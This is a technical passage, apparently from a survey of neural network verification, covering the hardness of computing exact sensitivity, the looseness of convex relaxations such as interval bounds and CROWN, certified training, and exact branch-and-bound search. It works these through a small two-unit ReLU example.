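Image classifiers have hundreds or thousands of inputs, but a controller may have only a few, such as the robot arm's two joint angles. One might hope that exact computation becomes practical when the number of inputs, d, is small.

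In one sense it does. Each of the n units in the first hidden layer divides the input space in two along a flat boundary, and n boundaries in d dimensions create at most about n^d cells. Inside a cell the second layer's inputs are linear, so its units divide the cell in the same way. If ℓ is the number of layers including the output layer, the network has at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions, each with its own linear formula. Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that lists all the regions and solves a linear program in each. It finds the exact maximum in time

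n^((ℓ−1)d) · poly(N),

where poly(N) is some polynomial in the size of the description.

In the running example, the lines x1 = x2 and x1 = −x2 divide the square into four regions, with the formulas 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1. A single hidden layer of 100 units with two inputs creates at most 5,051 regions, which a computer can handle easily. With three such layers the estimate rises to 100^6, or a trillion, and the method is infeasible for an image of 784 pixels.

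The running time is polynomial for any fixed ℓ and d, but the power of N depends on d. Complexity theorists prefer a time of the form g(d)·poly(N), where d affects only a multiplier, and they call a problem that can be solved in such a time fixed-parameter tractable. For N = 1,000 and d = 10, a time of 2^d·N is about a million steps, while N^d is 10^30.

Froese and colleagues prove that fixed-parameter tractability is very unlikely here. The clique network has exactly as many inputs as the clique has vertices, so a fixed-parameter method for networks would give one for finding cliques, the standard example of a problem believed to have none. Finding cliques is W[1]-hard, where W[1] is the lowest in a sequence of classes of increasingly difficult problems. Deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is W[1]-hard with one hidden layer, W[2]-hard with two, and so on up the sequence.

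The Exponential Time Hypothesis, if true, implies the sharper result that, for a fixed number of layers, no algorithm decides the question in time g(d)·N^o(d) for any function g. When the depth ℓ and the number of inputs d may both grow, Froese and colleagues also rule out running times such as N^(ℓ+d), where the two add in the exponent instead of multiplying. Listing all the regions is therefore close to the best possible method. It is not known whether the exponent could shrink by a constant factor, for instance from d to d/2, which would matter a great deal in practice.

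If the number of layers may grow, finding a positive output is NP-hard even with a single input (d = 1). In the proof, the input is a long number whose digits the first layers extract one at a time, and these digits specify which variables in a logical formula are true. A small input dimension is therefore weak assurance that the maximum of a very deep network is easy to compute.

### Convex networks and zonotopes

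Restricting the architecture might also make the maximum easier to compute. In an input-convex network, such as the running example, all weights after the first layer are zero or positive, which makes the output a convex function of the input. A polynomial-time algorithm can find the network's minimum output, so its maximum change might also be easy to find.

The weight vectors of the running example are (1, 1) and (1, −1). In each region, the slope of the output is the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on, so the possible slopes are the four subset sums (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 0). Their lengths are 0, √2, √2 and 2. The global Euclidean Lipschitz constant is the largest of these lengths, 2.

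The four sums are also the corners of a square. In general, take weight vectors a1, …, an and form every sum λ1·a1 + … + λn·an with each λ between 0 and 1. The resulting shape is called a zonotope. For a network with one hidden layer and output weights of 1, the Lipschitz constant is the distance from the origin to the farthest point of the zonotope, which is always a corner:

K = max ‖s1·a1 + … + sn·an‖, with each s equal to 0 or 1.

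The n units have 2^n subsets, but the zonotope has far fewer corners when the number of inputs d is small. With 100 units and two inputs it has at most 200 corners, and in general the number is of order n^(d−1).

This K is also an exact maximum in the sense of S*. If the first layer adds no constants, the output is 0 at the origin and proportional to distance from the origin along every ray. The largest output within Euclidean distance ε of the origin is then exactly K·ε.

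How hard K is to compute depends on how we measure distance between inputs, because that choice determines how we measure the length of a slope.

| Distance between inputs | Length of a slope | Time to compute K for a convex network with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| sum of the changes | largest entry | polynomial |
| largest single change | sum of the entries' sizes | 2^d times a polynomial |
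| Euclidean | Euclidean | n^(d−1) times a polynomial |

The row for the largest single change matters most for verification, because the usual perturbation set is a box. A convex function reaches its maximum over a box at one of the 2^d corners, so for a convex network with ten inputs, running the network 1,024 times is enough to find the maximum. The largest decrease is also easy to compute, because finding the minimum takes polynomial time. Exact sensitivity over a box is thus fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs for convex networks, but still infeasible for images.

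A Euclidean ball has no corners, and it was an open problem at a 2025 learning theory conference whether the Euclidean case is also fixed-parameter tractable. Several groups independently answered no in 2026. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) proves that deciding whether the Euclidean constant reaches a given value is NP-complete, and W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. This holds even if every output weight is 1 and each hidden unit has at most nine non-zero weights, all whole numbers. *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) extends the W[1]-hardness to every fixed rational p strictly between 1 and infinity, where p = 2 is the Euclidean case. It also shows that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, listing all the corners is essentially the best method. The paper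 mentions that an automated AI system had found a separate proof for the Euclidean case.

For these proofs, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana use a polygon whose corners all lie on a circle. Earlier constructions made spikes by subtracting some ReLUs from others, which isn't possible in a convex network. The polygon's edges supply the weight vectors, and a subset sum reaches the circle only at a corner, so each of the longest sums encodes one definite choice per polygon. Further coordinates hold a label for each choice, written as a vector of length 1. Two labels add up to a vector of length 2 only if they are equal, so the longest sum overall is the one whose choices agree.

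### Approximations that survive

Convex networks with one hidden layer allow good approximations when d is small. For any direction, adding up all the weight vectors that point at least partly that way gives the subset sum that extends farthest in that direction. The method computes this sum for many directions and keeps the longest. If one of these directions lies within 10 degrees of the true longest sum, the result is at least cos 10°, or about 98.5 per cent, of K.

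With two inputs, 18 evenly spaced directions are enough to find a length of at least 0.985K. The length found is a lower bound on K, and dividing it by 0.985 gives a certified upper bound. If the search on the running example finds (2, 0), we know that K is between 2 and 2.04 without listing any regions.

The number of directions grows exponentially with d. For a relative error of η, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana give a running time of (1/η)^O(d) times a polynomial, where O(d) is at most a constant times d. If the error is fixed, at 1 per cent for example, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d. They also prove that, unless every W[1] problem is fixed-parameter tractable, no deterministic method runs in time g(d) times a polynomial in both the network's size and 1/η, where g depends only on d.

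The best deterministic scheme that Das and colleagues report is by Cao and colleagues. Its running time includes a factor of η^(−(d−1)/2), where η is the error and d is the number of inputs. Halving the error therefore multiplies the running time by about 4 with 5 inputs and by about 1,000 with 21.

### Worst cases and trained networks

These theorems all concern the worst network of a given size. NP-hardness doesn't imply that hard networks are common, or that training ever produces one. Jordan and Dimakis's exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. They note that the solvers it relies on usually finish much sooner, but they think the method is unlikely to work on the largest image classifiers. König's complete verifiers also settled many, but not all, of the questions they were given.

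The objection is right, but it doesn't yet provide a guarantee. To rely on the problem being easy for trained networks, an engineer would need to know which property makes it easy and check that a given network has it. Froese and colleagues rule out one plausible property, sparse and moderate weights. The problem is still hard for their networks with one hidden layer, which have only a few non-zero weights per unit, none of them very large. A small number of linear regions would make the problem tractable, but they know of no natural assumption that ensures this, and they consider it unclear whether networks trained on real data would satisfy one.

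They suggest instead that designers choose an architecture that is easier to verify, such as a convex one, or train the network partly for ease of verification. For an existing network, the practical test is to run the verifier and see whether it finishes, or whether its bound falls below the limit.

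## Certified upper bounds and why they exceed the maximum

To prove a bound, a verifier replaces the network with a simpler description that includes everything the network can do and some things it can't. The bound is the largest output change the description allows. Methods differ in what the description leaves out and how much computing they need. On the running example, whose exact maximum is 2, their bounds range from 2 to 4.

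### Norm products and intervals

The simplest method, the norm product, multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers, which gave 2 · 2 = 4 on the running example. If we measure a change by its largest entry, a layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of its weight matrix. Each row holds the weights into one unit. The first layer has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the output layer has the single row (1, 1), so the sum is 2 for every row.

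Interval propagation computes a range for every unit. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs a number between 0 and 2, and their sum lies between 0 and 4. The first unit reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1), so the method adds two maxima that can't occur together.

The two methods agree here by coincidence. If the second unit computed 0.1·(x1 − x2), its largest value would be 0.2 and the interval bound would fall to 2.2. The norm product would stay at 4, because it uses only the largest row in each layer. But the norm product holds for every starting input, so it needs to be computed only once.

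### Linear bounds

Suppose a unit's input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. The straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph lies above the graph in between:

ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2 this becomes ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2. Adding the lines for the two units gives

(x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The x2 terms cancel, which can't happen with intervals. The bound still exceeds 2 because at (1, 0) each line equals 1.5, while each unit outputs only 1.

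For deeper networks, the usual procedure works backwards from the output. The standard version is CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2018. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer, then replaces each unit that has a positive weight with a line above its graph and each unit with a negative weight with a line below. The result is a linear formula in the previous layer's units, and the procedure repeats until only the network's inputs remain. The bound is the largest value of the final formula over the perturbation set.

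The line below a unit can be αz for any α between 0 and 1. CROWN uses α = 0 if −l is at least u, and α = 1 otherwise. Suppose the running example subtracted its second unit instead of adding it. The line above the first unit and the line 0 below the second give the upper bound (x1 + x2 + 2)/2. Its largest value is 2, which is the exact maximum of that network. With α = 1 for the second unit, the bound would be 3.

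A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to minimize the final bound. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time. For example, the output z/2 − ReLU(z) has a maximum of 0 for z between −2 and 2. Setting α = 0 or α = 1 gives a bound of 1, while α = 1/2 gives a bound of 0. On the running example, the slopes make no difference because both output weights are positive, so the bound uses only the upper lines.

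Computing the lines requires l and u for every unit, and each of these ranges takes a separate backward pass through the earlier layers. This makes CROWN much slower than interval arithmetic, and α-CROWN repeats the passes at every step of its search. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović et al., 2021) reports that an attempt to train an image classifier with CROWN ran out of memory, though the network had only four layers.

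The triangle relaxation uses both lower lines, 0 and z, and the upper line to enclose the graph of each unstable ReLU in a triangle. A linear program then finds the largest output that all the triangles allow. On the running example this is still 3, since the inputs (1, 0) with both units at 1.5 satisfy every condition. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations*, note that the triangles give tighter bounds than α-CROWN when the ranges of the units are good enough, but require more computation.

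### Semidefinite and joint bounds

Products of variables can describe a ReLU exactly. If a unit has input z and output y, then y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y·(y − z) = 0, and the last condition forces y to be either 0 or z. A semidefinite relaxation treats every product of two quantities, such as y1·x2, as a new variable and arranges these variables in a square matrix. If the new variables equaled the products they replace, the matrix would have rank 1, meaning that every entry would be the product of two numbers from a single list. That condition is too hard to impose, so the relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, which roughly means that no square can be negative.

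On the running example, write s for the sum of the two units' outputs and d for their difference. Adding the two product conditions and rearranging gives

(s − x1)² + (d − x2)² = x1² + x2² ≤ 2.

The second square is at least zero, so s − x1 is at most √2 and s is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The semidefinite relaxation gives exactly this bound. Unlike the interval and linear bounds, it is low enough to prove the limit of 2.5.

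The matrix has a row for every unit, so a network with 1,000 units needs about half a million separate entries. Jovanović and colleagues say semidefinite methods are limited to smaller networks, whereas linear relaxations can handle a 34-layer image classifier.

Describing each ReLU in terms of its separate inputs instead of their total also tightens the bound, and takes less computation. Since x1 is at most 1, ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2 and ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. Adding these gives an upper bound of 2, which is the exact maximum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja et al., 2020) bases its method on inequalities of this kind, and its faster algorithm gives tighter bounds than any method restricted to triangles could. However, Anderson and colleagues point out that this relaxation may need exponentially many inequalities, and that it performs worse overall than the one-unit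 relaxation inside a search that splits the problem into cases.

Multi-neuron relaxations describe several units of a layer together. The inputs to the two ReLUs, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, can reach (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (2, 2). The tightest joint relaxation of the two units again gives a bound of 2. A group of k units can have up to 2^k on/off patterns, so the groups have to stay small.

| Method | Bound | What it describes | Main cost |
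|---|---|---|---|
| norm product | 4 | each layer by one number | one matrix computation per layer |
| intervals | 4 | each unit by a range | about two runs of the network |
| CROWN | 3 | each unit by two lines | a backward pass for each unit |
| α-CROWN | 3 | the same, with adjustable slopes | many rounds of those passes |
| triangle relaxation | 3 | each unit by a triangle | a linear program for each unit |
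| semidefinite | 2.41 | products of pairs of quantities | a matrix with a row for each unit |
| one ReLU with its separate inputs | 2 | each unit and the inputs it adds up | possibly exponentially many inequalities |
| several ReLUs together | 2 | groups of units in a layer | exponential in the size of the group |

### Where the looseness comes from

Moving the starting point of the running example separates two sources of error. From (3, 0), with changes of up to 1, both units receive inputs between 1 and 5, so they are always on. The network is then 2·x1, and the exact maximum change is 2. The linear bound is also 2, because a unit that stays on needs no relaxation. Interval arithmetic bounds each unit between 1 and 5 and the output between 2 and 10. Since the starting output is 6, the interval bound is 4. The excess of 2 comes entirely from lost dependence. x2 enters one unit with a plus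 sign and the other with a minus sign, so it cancels in the exact output, but interval arithmetic counts it twice.

If the inputs can change by up to 2, the units receive inputs between −1 and 7, so both become unstable. The exact maximum is 4 and the linear bound is 4.5. Wider perturbation sets make more units unstable and increase the error in each one. For a unit with inputs between −r and r, the upper line is too high by r/2 at z = 0.

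Depth adds to both errors, because the ranges computed for one layer determine the lines for the next. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures this effect for intervals. It defines "propagation tightness" as the width of the smallest box that contains all the true outputs, divided by the width of the box that interval propagation computes, so a value of 1 means the intervals are exact. In the running example, started from (3, 0), the tightness is 0.5.

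For a network of two linear layers with random weights, the expected tightness is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of hidden units. With 500 units it is about 0.056, so the intervals are about 18 times too wide. The expected tightness also falls exponentially with depth. With six such layers it is at most 0.056³, so the intervals are more than 5,000 times too wide. The theorems cover untrained networks without ReLUs, but experiments with random ReLU networks showed the same dependence on width and depth.

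### The convex relaxation barrier

A linear bound can be loose because of the relaxation itself or because of the shortcuts that fast methods take in solving it. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman and colleagues separated these causes by solving the triangle relaxation fully, with linear programs for the range of every unit. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes and used more than 22 years of processor time.

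The table gives their results for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units each. As in Tjeng and colleagues' results, the figures are bounds on the adversarial error. The attack gives a lower bound, and the last two columns give upper bounds. The exact search was limited to an hour per problem, so it sometimes produced a range instead of an exact value.

| Training | Perturbation size | Attack | Exact search | Triangles, solved fully | Fast greedy method |
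|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| certified | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the adversarially trained network, solving the relaxation fully lowered the bound by about 10 points but left it at least 27 points above the true error. Most of the gap therefore came from the triangles. Salman and colleagues also prove that solving the dual of the relaxation, as several verifiers do, can't give a better bound. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

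The barrier applies to methods that relax each ReLU separately as a function of its total input, so the semidefinite and joint methods above can give tighter bounds than it allows. The networks were also small, and the last row shows that the barrier matters much less for a network trained to be easy to verify.

More recent measurements show a similar ordering of the methods. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) compares eight verifiers on 32 networks. On most of them, intervals and a version of CROWN that takes the units' ranges from intervals were far less precise than the other methods. The precise methods had similar precision but very different running times, so a slower method doesn't necessarily give a tighter bound.

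### What relaxations can express

Perhaps a designer could rewrite a network so that a cheap method bounds it exactly. This is possible for the running example on its original perturbation set. Replace the output f by

h = 2 − ReLU(2 − f).

The true output never exceeds 2 on this set, so h equals f there. Interval arithmetic bounds f between 0 and 4, so 2 − f lies between −2 and 2, its ReLU between 0 and 2, and h between 0 and 2. The interval bound falls from 4 to 2, the exact maximum. But if each input may change by only 0.5, the exact maximum is 1, while the interval bound for h is still 2.

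A rewriting that works for every box of inputs is harder to find, and for some functions it doesn't exist. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, study the function max(x, y). The obvious network for it is y + ReLU(x − y). With both inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives

y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5,

although the maximum is 1. They prove that no finite ReLU network for this function, however large, has exact triangle bounds on every box. Yet finding the true maximum is trivial, because the function never decreases as its inputs grow, so one only needs to evaluate it at the upper corner of the box.

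The same paper finds that functions of a single input are easier. Every increasing or decreasing piecewise linear function can be represented by some network for which interval bounds are exact, and every convex one by some network for which triangle bounds are exact. With two inputs, only exact bounds are difficult. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that, for every continuous function and every error above zero, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within that error. A safety argument rarely needs more than that, but the theorem does not establish whether training would find such a network.

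Joint treatment of the units in a layer doesn't guarantee exactness either, as Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove with a small example. Its first layer computes

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5) and u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5),

with both inputs between −1 and 1, and later layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. The pair (u1, u2) can reach (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not their midpoint (1, 1), because u1 + u2 is at most 1 when both are positive. The output is therefore never below 1. A convex description that contains two points must also contain their midpoint. Even the best description of the first layer therefore includes (1, 1), where the output would be 0.

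Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 multiplies this error by 1,000, so the error has no upper limit. The result extends to relaxations that treat any fixed number of consecutive layers together. But adding a polynomial number of suitable ReLU units can make the joint method exact for any ReLU network. No relaxation that treats units one at a time has this property, as the example of max(x, y) shows.

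### Certified training

Developers can also change the network to suit the method. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. Adversarial training computes the loss at an input found by an attack, which gives a lower bound on the worst loss in the perturbation set. Certified training computes the loss from certified bounds on the outputs, which gives an upper bound on the worst loss. This upper bound is a formula in the weights, so gradient descent can lower it.

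Interval bounds exceed the maximum mainly because they ignore cancellation. When both units of the running example are on, x2 reaches the output along two paths, with weights 1 and −1. These weights sum to 0, but interval arithmetic adds their absolute values and gets 2. Mao, Müller and colleagues prove that intervals are exact for every box in a two-layer linear network only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. They also show that if a network that meets this condition has 10 inputs, 10 outputs and no zeros in its overall matrix, a designer can freely choose only 19 of the matrix's 100 signs.

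They then measured the tightness of ReLU networks trained by different methods to classify small colour images. The next table covers perturbations of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. "Certified" is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which robustness is proved. Of the training methods, COLT doesn't use intervals, IBP-R uses them only as a small penalty, and SABR propagates them for a small part of the perturbation set.

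| Training | Accuracy | Tightness of intervals | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial | 81.2% | 0.001 | not reported |
| COLT | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| SABR | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| intervals only | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |

Each row of the table has tighter intervals and lower accuracy than the row above it. Interval training made the intervals nearly exact but lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. It didn't certify the most images, because a more precise verifier checked the networks afterwards and could prove robustness without such tight intervals. For perturbations of 8/255, where the bounds are looser to begin with, the two methods with the tightest intervals also certified the most images, about 31 per cent each.

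The tightness figures apply strictly only to perturbations too small to switch any unit on or off. On a small digit classifier, exact computation showed an average error of less than 0.5 per cent for perturbations up to 0.05, and 2.2 per cent at 0.1.

### Tighter bounds can train worse networks

Training with a tighter relaxation usually gives worse networks than training with intervals, even though intervals are so loose. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same digit classifier with each of five relaxations, then certified each resulting network with the relaxation used to train it, for perturbations of up to 0.3. The network trained with intervals was certified on 86.8 per cent of the test images. The network trained with CROWN, the tightest of the five on an ordinarily trained network, was certified on 70.2 per cent. Across four image datasets, no tighter relaxation consistently beat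 intervals.

With perfect training, a tighter relaxation would never give worse certified results than a looser one. If one relaxation is always tighter than another, it certifies every image that the looser one does, so the best possible network for the tighter relaxation certifies at least as many images as the best for the looser one. When training with the tighter relaxation gives worse results, gradient descent must therefore be failing to find that network.

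One reason is that some bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. An example is the output ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x is between −1 and 1 and w is an adjustable weight. When w ≤ 0, CROWN uses the lower line 0 and proves that the output is at least 1. When w becomes slightly positive, CROWN switches to the lower line with slope 1 and proves only that the output is at least w, which is close to 0. A gradient computed just before the jump does not reflect it.

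The other reason is what Jovanović and colleagues call sensitivity. If the first layer's weights move along a line, interval bounds change as piecewise linear functions. CROWN divides by the width of each unit's range, so its bounds become ratios of polynomials. By a worst-case estimate, their degree could reach 60,000 in a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

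These two properties fit the results of the five relaxations, though with so few methods other explanations might fit as well. Jovanović and colleagues provide better evidence from a further experiment, in which they deliberately loosened intervals by adding a margin ω at both ends of every range before each ReLU. The certified share fell from 85.4 per cent at ω = 0.01 to 73.4 per cent at ω = 2, so looseness does harm training when the bounds have no jumps. They then tried slightly tighter variants with jumps. At ω = 3, a variant with few jumps certified 73.8 per cent, against 45.4 per cent for the smooth version. At ω = 1.5, a variant with many jumps certified only 11.3 per cent, against 77.3 per cent for the smooth version.

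Current methods avoid the problem by mixing the lower and upper bounds on the worst loss. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) adversarially train a teacher network, then train a second network to give the same answers on attacked inputs as the teacher gives on the clean ones. An interval loss makes the second network easier to verify. The mixed loss is not a bound on the worst loss, but the certificates are still valid because a sound verifier proves them after training.

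Melis and colleagues report the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks on several standard benchmarks. Their method certifies up to 5.4 percentage points more images than a rival that transfers the teacher's internal features instead of its answers. In Mao, Müller and colleagues' 2023 study, the best networks classified 98.99 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, and 98.32 per cent were certified for perturbations of 0.1. For small colour images and perturbations of 8/255, the figures were only 51.56 and 34.95 per cent. Certified training therefore reduces accuracy much more on harder tasks than on easy ones, where the loss is small.

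### A small maximum or an easy bound

Retraining can lower a certified bound without lowering the exact maximum. In the running example, replacing f with the capped output h lowers the interval bound from 4 to 2, but the exact maximum stays at 2. By contrast, halving both output weights lowers the interval bound from 4 to 2 and the exact maximum from 2 to 1.

Certified training appears to lower the certified bound both by making the network more robust and by making the bound tighter, and Salman and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of each effect. The earlier table includes an adversarially trained and a certified-trained digit classifier with the same architecture and perturbation size. Fully solving the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound on adversarial error of 61.59 per cent for the first and 17.24 per cent for the second, a difference of about 44 points. The true adversarial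 error is between 16.25 and 34.37 per cent for the first and exactly 14.45 per cent for the second, a difference of between 2 and 20 points. The second network is therefore more robust, but at least 24 of the 44 points come from a tighter bound. These figures come from one pair of small networks, and the proportions may differ for others.

Either kind of change is enough if the network only has to meet a limit. An attack can help tell the two apart. On the capped network, the input (1, 0) still moves the output by 2, so the maximum hasn't fallen.

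## Exact search in algorithms, experiments and competitions

A linear relaxation is inexact only at unstable neurons, so a verifier can remove the error at such a neuron by treating its on and off states as separate cases. Branch and bound repeats this step, computing a bound for each case, splitting the case further if the bound is too high, and discarding it if the bound is low enough. The number of cases can double with each unstable neuron, consistent with the hardness results, but on many trained networks the search ends long before reaching that worst case.

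### Splitting the running example

Suppose the limit is 2.5. The linear relaxation gives a bound of 3, so the verifier splits on the first neuron, whose input is x1 + x2.

If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, this neuron is off and contributes nothing. The second neuron keeps its upper line, and the output is at most

(x1 − x2 + 2)/2 ≤ 2.

That is below the limit, so the verifier discards the case. If x1 + x2 ≥ 0, the first neuron passes its input on unchanged, and the output is at most

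x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3.

Here the split has not tightened the bound. The formula reaches 3 at (1, 1), where the second neuron outputs 0 but its upper line gives 1, so the verifier splits on the second neuron as well. The output is x1 + x2 if x1 − x2 ≤ 0 and 2·x1 if x1 − x2 ≥ 0, and neither can exceed 2. The bounds for the three remaining cases together prove that S* ≤ 2, and the input (1, 0) shows that S* ≥ 2.

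The order of the splits affects how much work the search takes. If the second neuron's output weight were 0.1 instead of 1, the maximum would still be 2 and the relaxation would give 2.1. Splitting on the first neuron would leave the bound at 2.1 in one case, while splitting on the second would lower it to 2 in both. The second neuron is the better one to split despite its smaller weight, because the relaxation reaches 2.1 at (1, 1), where the first neuron's upper line is exact and the whole error comes from the second.

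A verifier can also split the input region, as Xiang and colleagues did with their cells. This method suits networks with few inputs and can bring the bound arbitrarily close to S*, but the bound may never reach it. In a small square of side h at the corner (1, 1), the second neuron's input still ranges from −h to h, and the linear bound is 2 + h/2 however small h is. Splitting on the neuron itself removes that error.

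### Encoding a ReLU with an integer variable

General-purpose optimisation software can carry out the same search. It needs the network in the form of a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables may take only whole-number values. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng and colleagues give each unstable neuron a variable a that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, its output y must satisfy

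y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

The four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly. When a = 0, the conditions y ≥ 0 and y ≤ u·a give y = 0, and z cannot be positive. When a = 1, the conditions y ≥ z and y ≤ z − l·(1 − a) give y = z, and z cannot be negative.

If the solver lets the variable a take any value from 0 to 1, the result is the triangle relaxation. In the running example, setting a = 0.75 for both neurons at the input (1, 0) lets each output 1.5, which gives the same bound of 3 as before. The solver then picks a variable with a fractional value and tries 0 and 1 in turn, which is the neuron split described above.

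The encoding is much faster to solve when l and u are tight. If the range doesn't contain zero, the neuron is stable and needs no integer variable. Tjeng and colleagues compute each range by interval arithmetic and solve a linear program only where that leaves the sign of z undetermined. On a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, their full method took 3.5 seconds per image. Solving linear programs for every neuron raised the time to 7.8 seconds. Computing the ranges for all possible images instead of the perturbation set raised it to 58 seconds, plus an hour of preparation. Replacing l and u with a symmetric range from −M to M, as three of four earlier encodings had done, raised it to about 4,600 seconds.

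### Lazy splits and splits on a graphics processor

*Reluplex* uses a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that such solvers struggle with networks because each ReLU adds a choice between two cases to conditions that are otherwise linear.

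Reluplex delays splitting a ReLU into its two cases for as long as it can. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the solver temporarily lets a neuron's input and output disagree and repairs them as it goes. Suppose we ask whether the output of the running example can reach 2.5. The solver may propose the input (1, 0) with both neurons outputting 1.25. The sum is right, but each neuron should output 1. Lowering one output to 1 pushes the other up to 1.5. Since no input reaches 2.5, no series of repairs can succeed, and the solver must eventually split. On other questions, the repairs succeed or the linear conditions alone rule out a violation. *DeepSafe* (2017) attributes the method's speed to the many ReLU conditions it can safely ignore.

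Most of the leading tools now bound each case with CROWN's backward passes, which run quickly on a graphics processor, instead of solving a linear program. The condition that defines a case then enters the bound through a multiplier β. Take the network ReLU(x1 + x2) + x1 + x2 on the usual square, in the case where x1 + x2 ≤ 0. The ReLU outputs 0, so the network's output is x1 + x2. A verifier that ignores the condition bounds this by 2. But for any β ≥ 0, subtracting β·(x1 + x2) never lowers the output in this case, so (1 − β)·(x1 + x2) is also an upper bound. Setting β = 1 gives a bound of 0, which is the exact maximum. The tool α,β-CROWN, named partly after these multipliers, adjusts them along with the slopes of the lower lines.

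### From yes-or-no answers to the maximum

A branch-and-bound optimiser can find S* directly. It tracks L, the largest output change found so far, and U, the highest upper bound among the cases not yet discarded. The search ends when L and U meet, and stopping it earlier still gives a valid interval for S*.

Many verifiers only determine whether the output can exceed a given limit, but a user can still find S* to any accuracy by bisection. The search starts with the interval from 2, the value found by the attack, to 4, the interval bound. The user first checks whether the output can exceed the midpoint, 3. It cannot, so S* lies between 2 and 3. The next two queries use 2.5 and 2.25, and each query halves the interval. Reducing the width below 0.01 takes eight queries, which bring it to about 0.008.

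In general, the number of queries is

log2((U − L)/w), rounded up,

where w is the width that the user wants. Each further decimal place takes three or four more queries. A better bound at the start saves little, since beginning at 3 instead of 4 removes just one query. When the answer is yes, the counterexample may exceed the midpoint by a good deal and shorten the search. Tjeng and colleagues mention the same procedure for finding the smallest perturbation that changes a classification.

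The search needs few queries, but they are not equally hard. In the running example, the relaxation settles the query at 3 without any splits, while the queries at 2.5 and all the lower limits need two. On a large network, if the limit is just above S*, the verifier must make the bound for every case almost exact before it can discard that case. The last few queries may therefore take most of the time, or never finish. If a query times out, the interval is still valid but does not get narrower.

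### Collision avoidance and handwritten digits

The main test of Reluplex was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs arranged in six layers. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft's positions and movements and scores five advisories. These networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier exact tools could handle. Ladner and colleagues recall that the original runs took from seconds to days and that some never finished. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300, or about 10^90, on/off patterns, so every run that finished must have skipped nearly all of them.

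The yearly verification contest still uses the same networks, with 186 questions and a limit of 116 seconds for each. In 2026, three tools settled all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 violations. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 questions. Newer computers account for some of the improvement, but a tool that never splits settled only 92 questions.

Tjeng and colleagues extended exact search from these small controllers to image classifiers. Their solver found the smallest adversarial perturbation of a digit 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. They took the Reluplex times from another paper, so the computers may have differed, though hardly by enough to explain the speedup. For two of their digit classifiers, the solver determined whether an adversarial perturbation existed for every test image at every perturbation size they tried. Checking one full test set took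 about ten hours on eight processor cores, roughly as long as training the network on one graphics processor.

The standard attack missed some of the violations that exact search found. It was most likely to miss a violation when the smallest perturbation that changes the image's class was close to the permitted size. Engineers most need an exact answer for these images, because they lie nearest the boundary between safe and unsafe.

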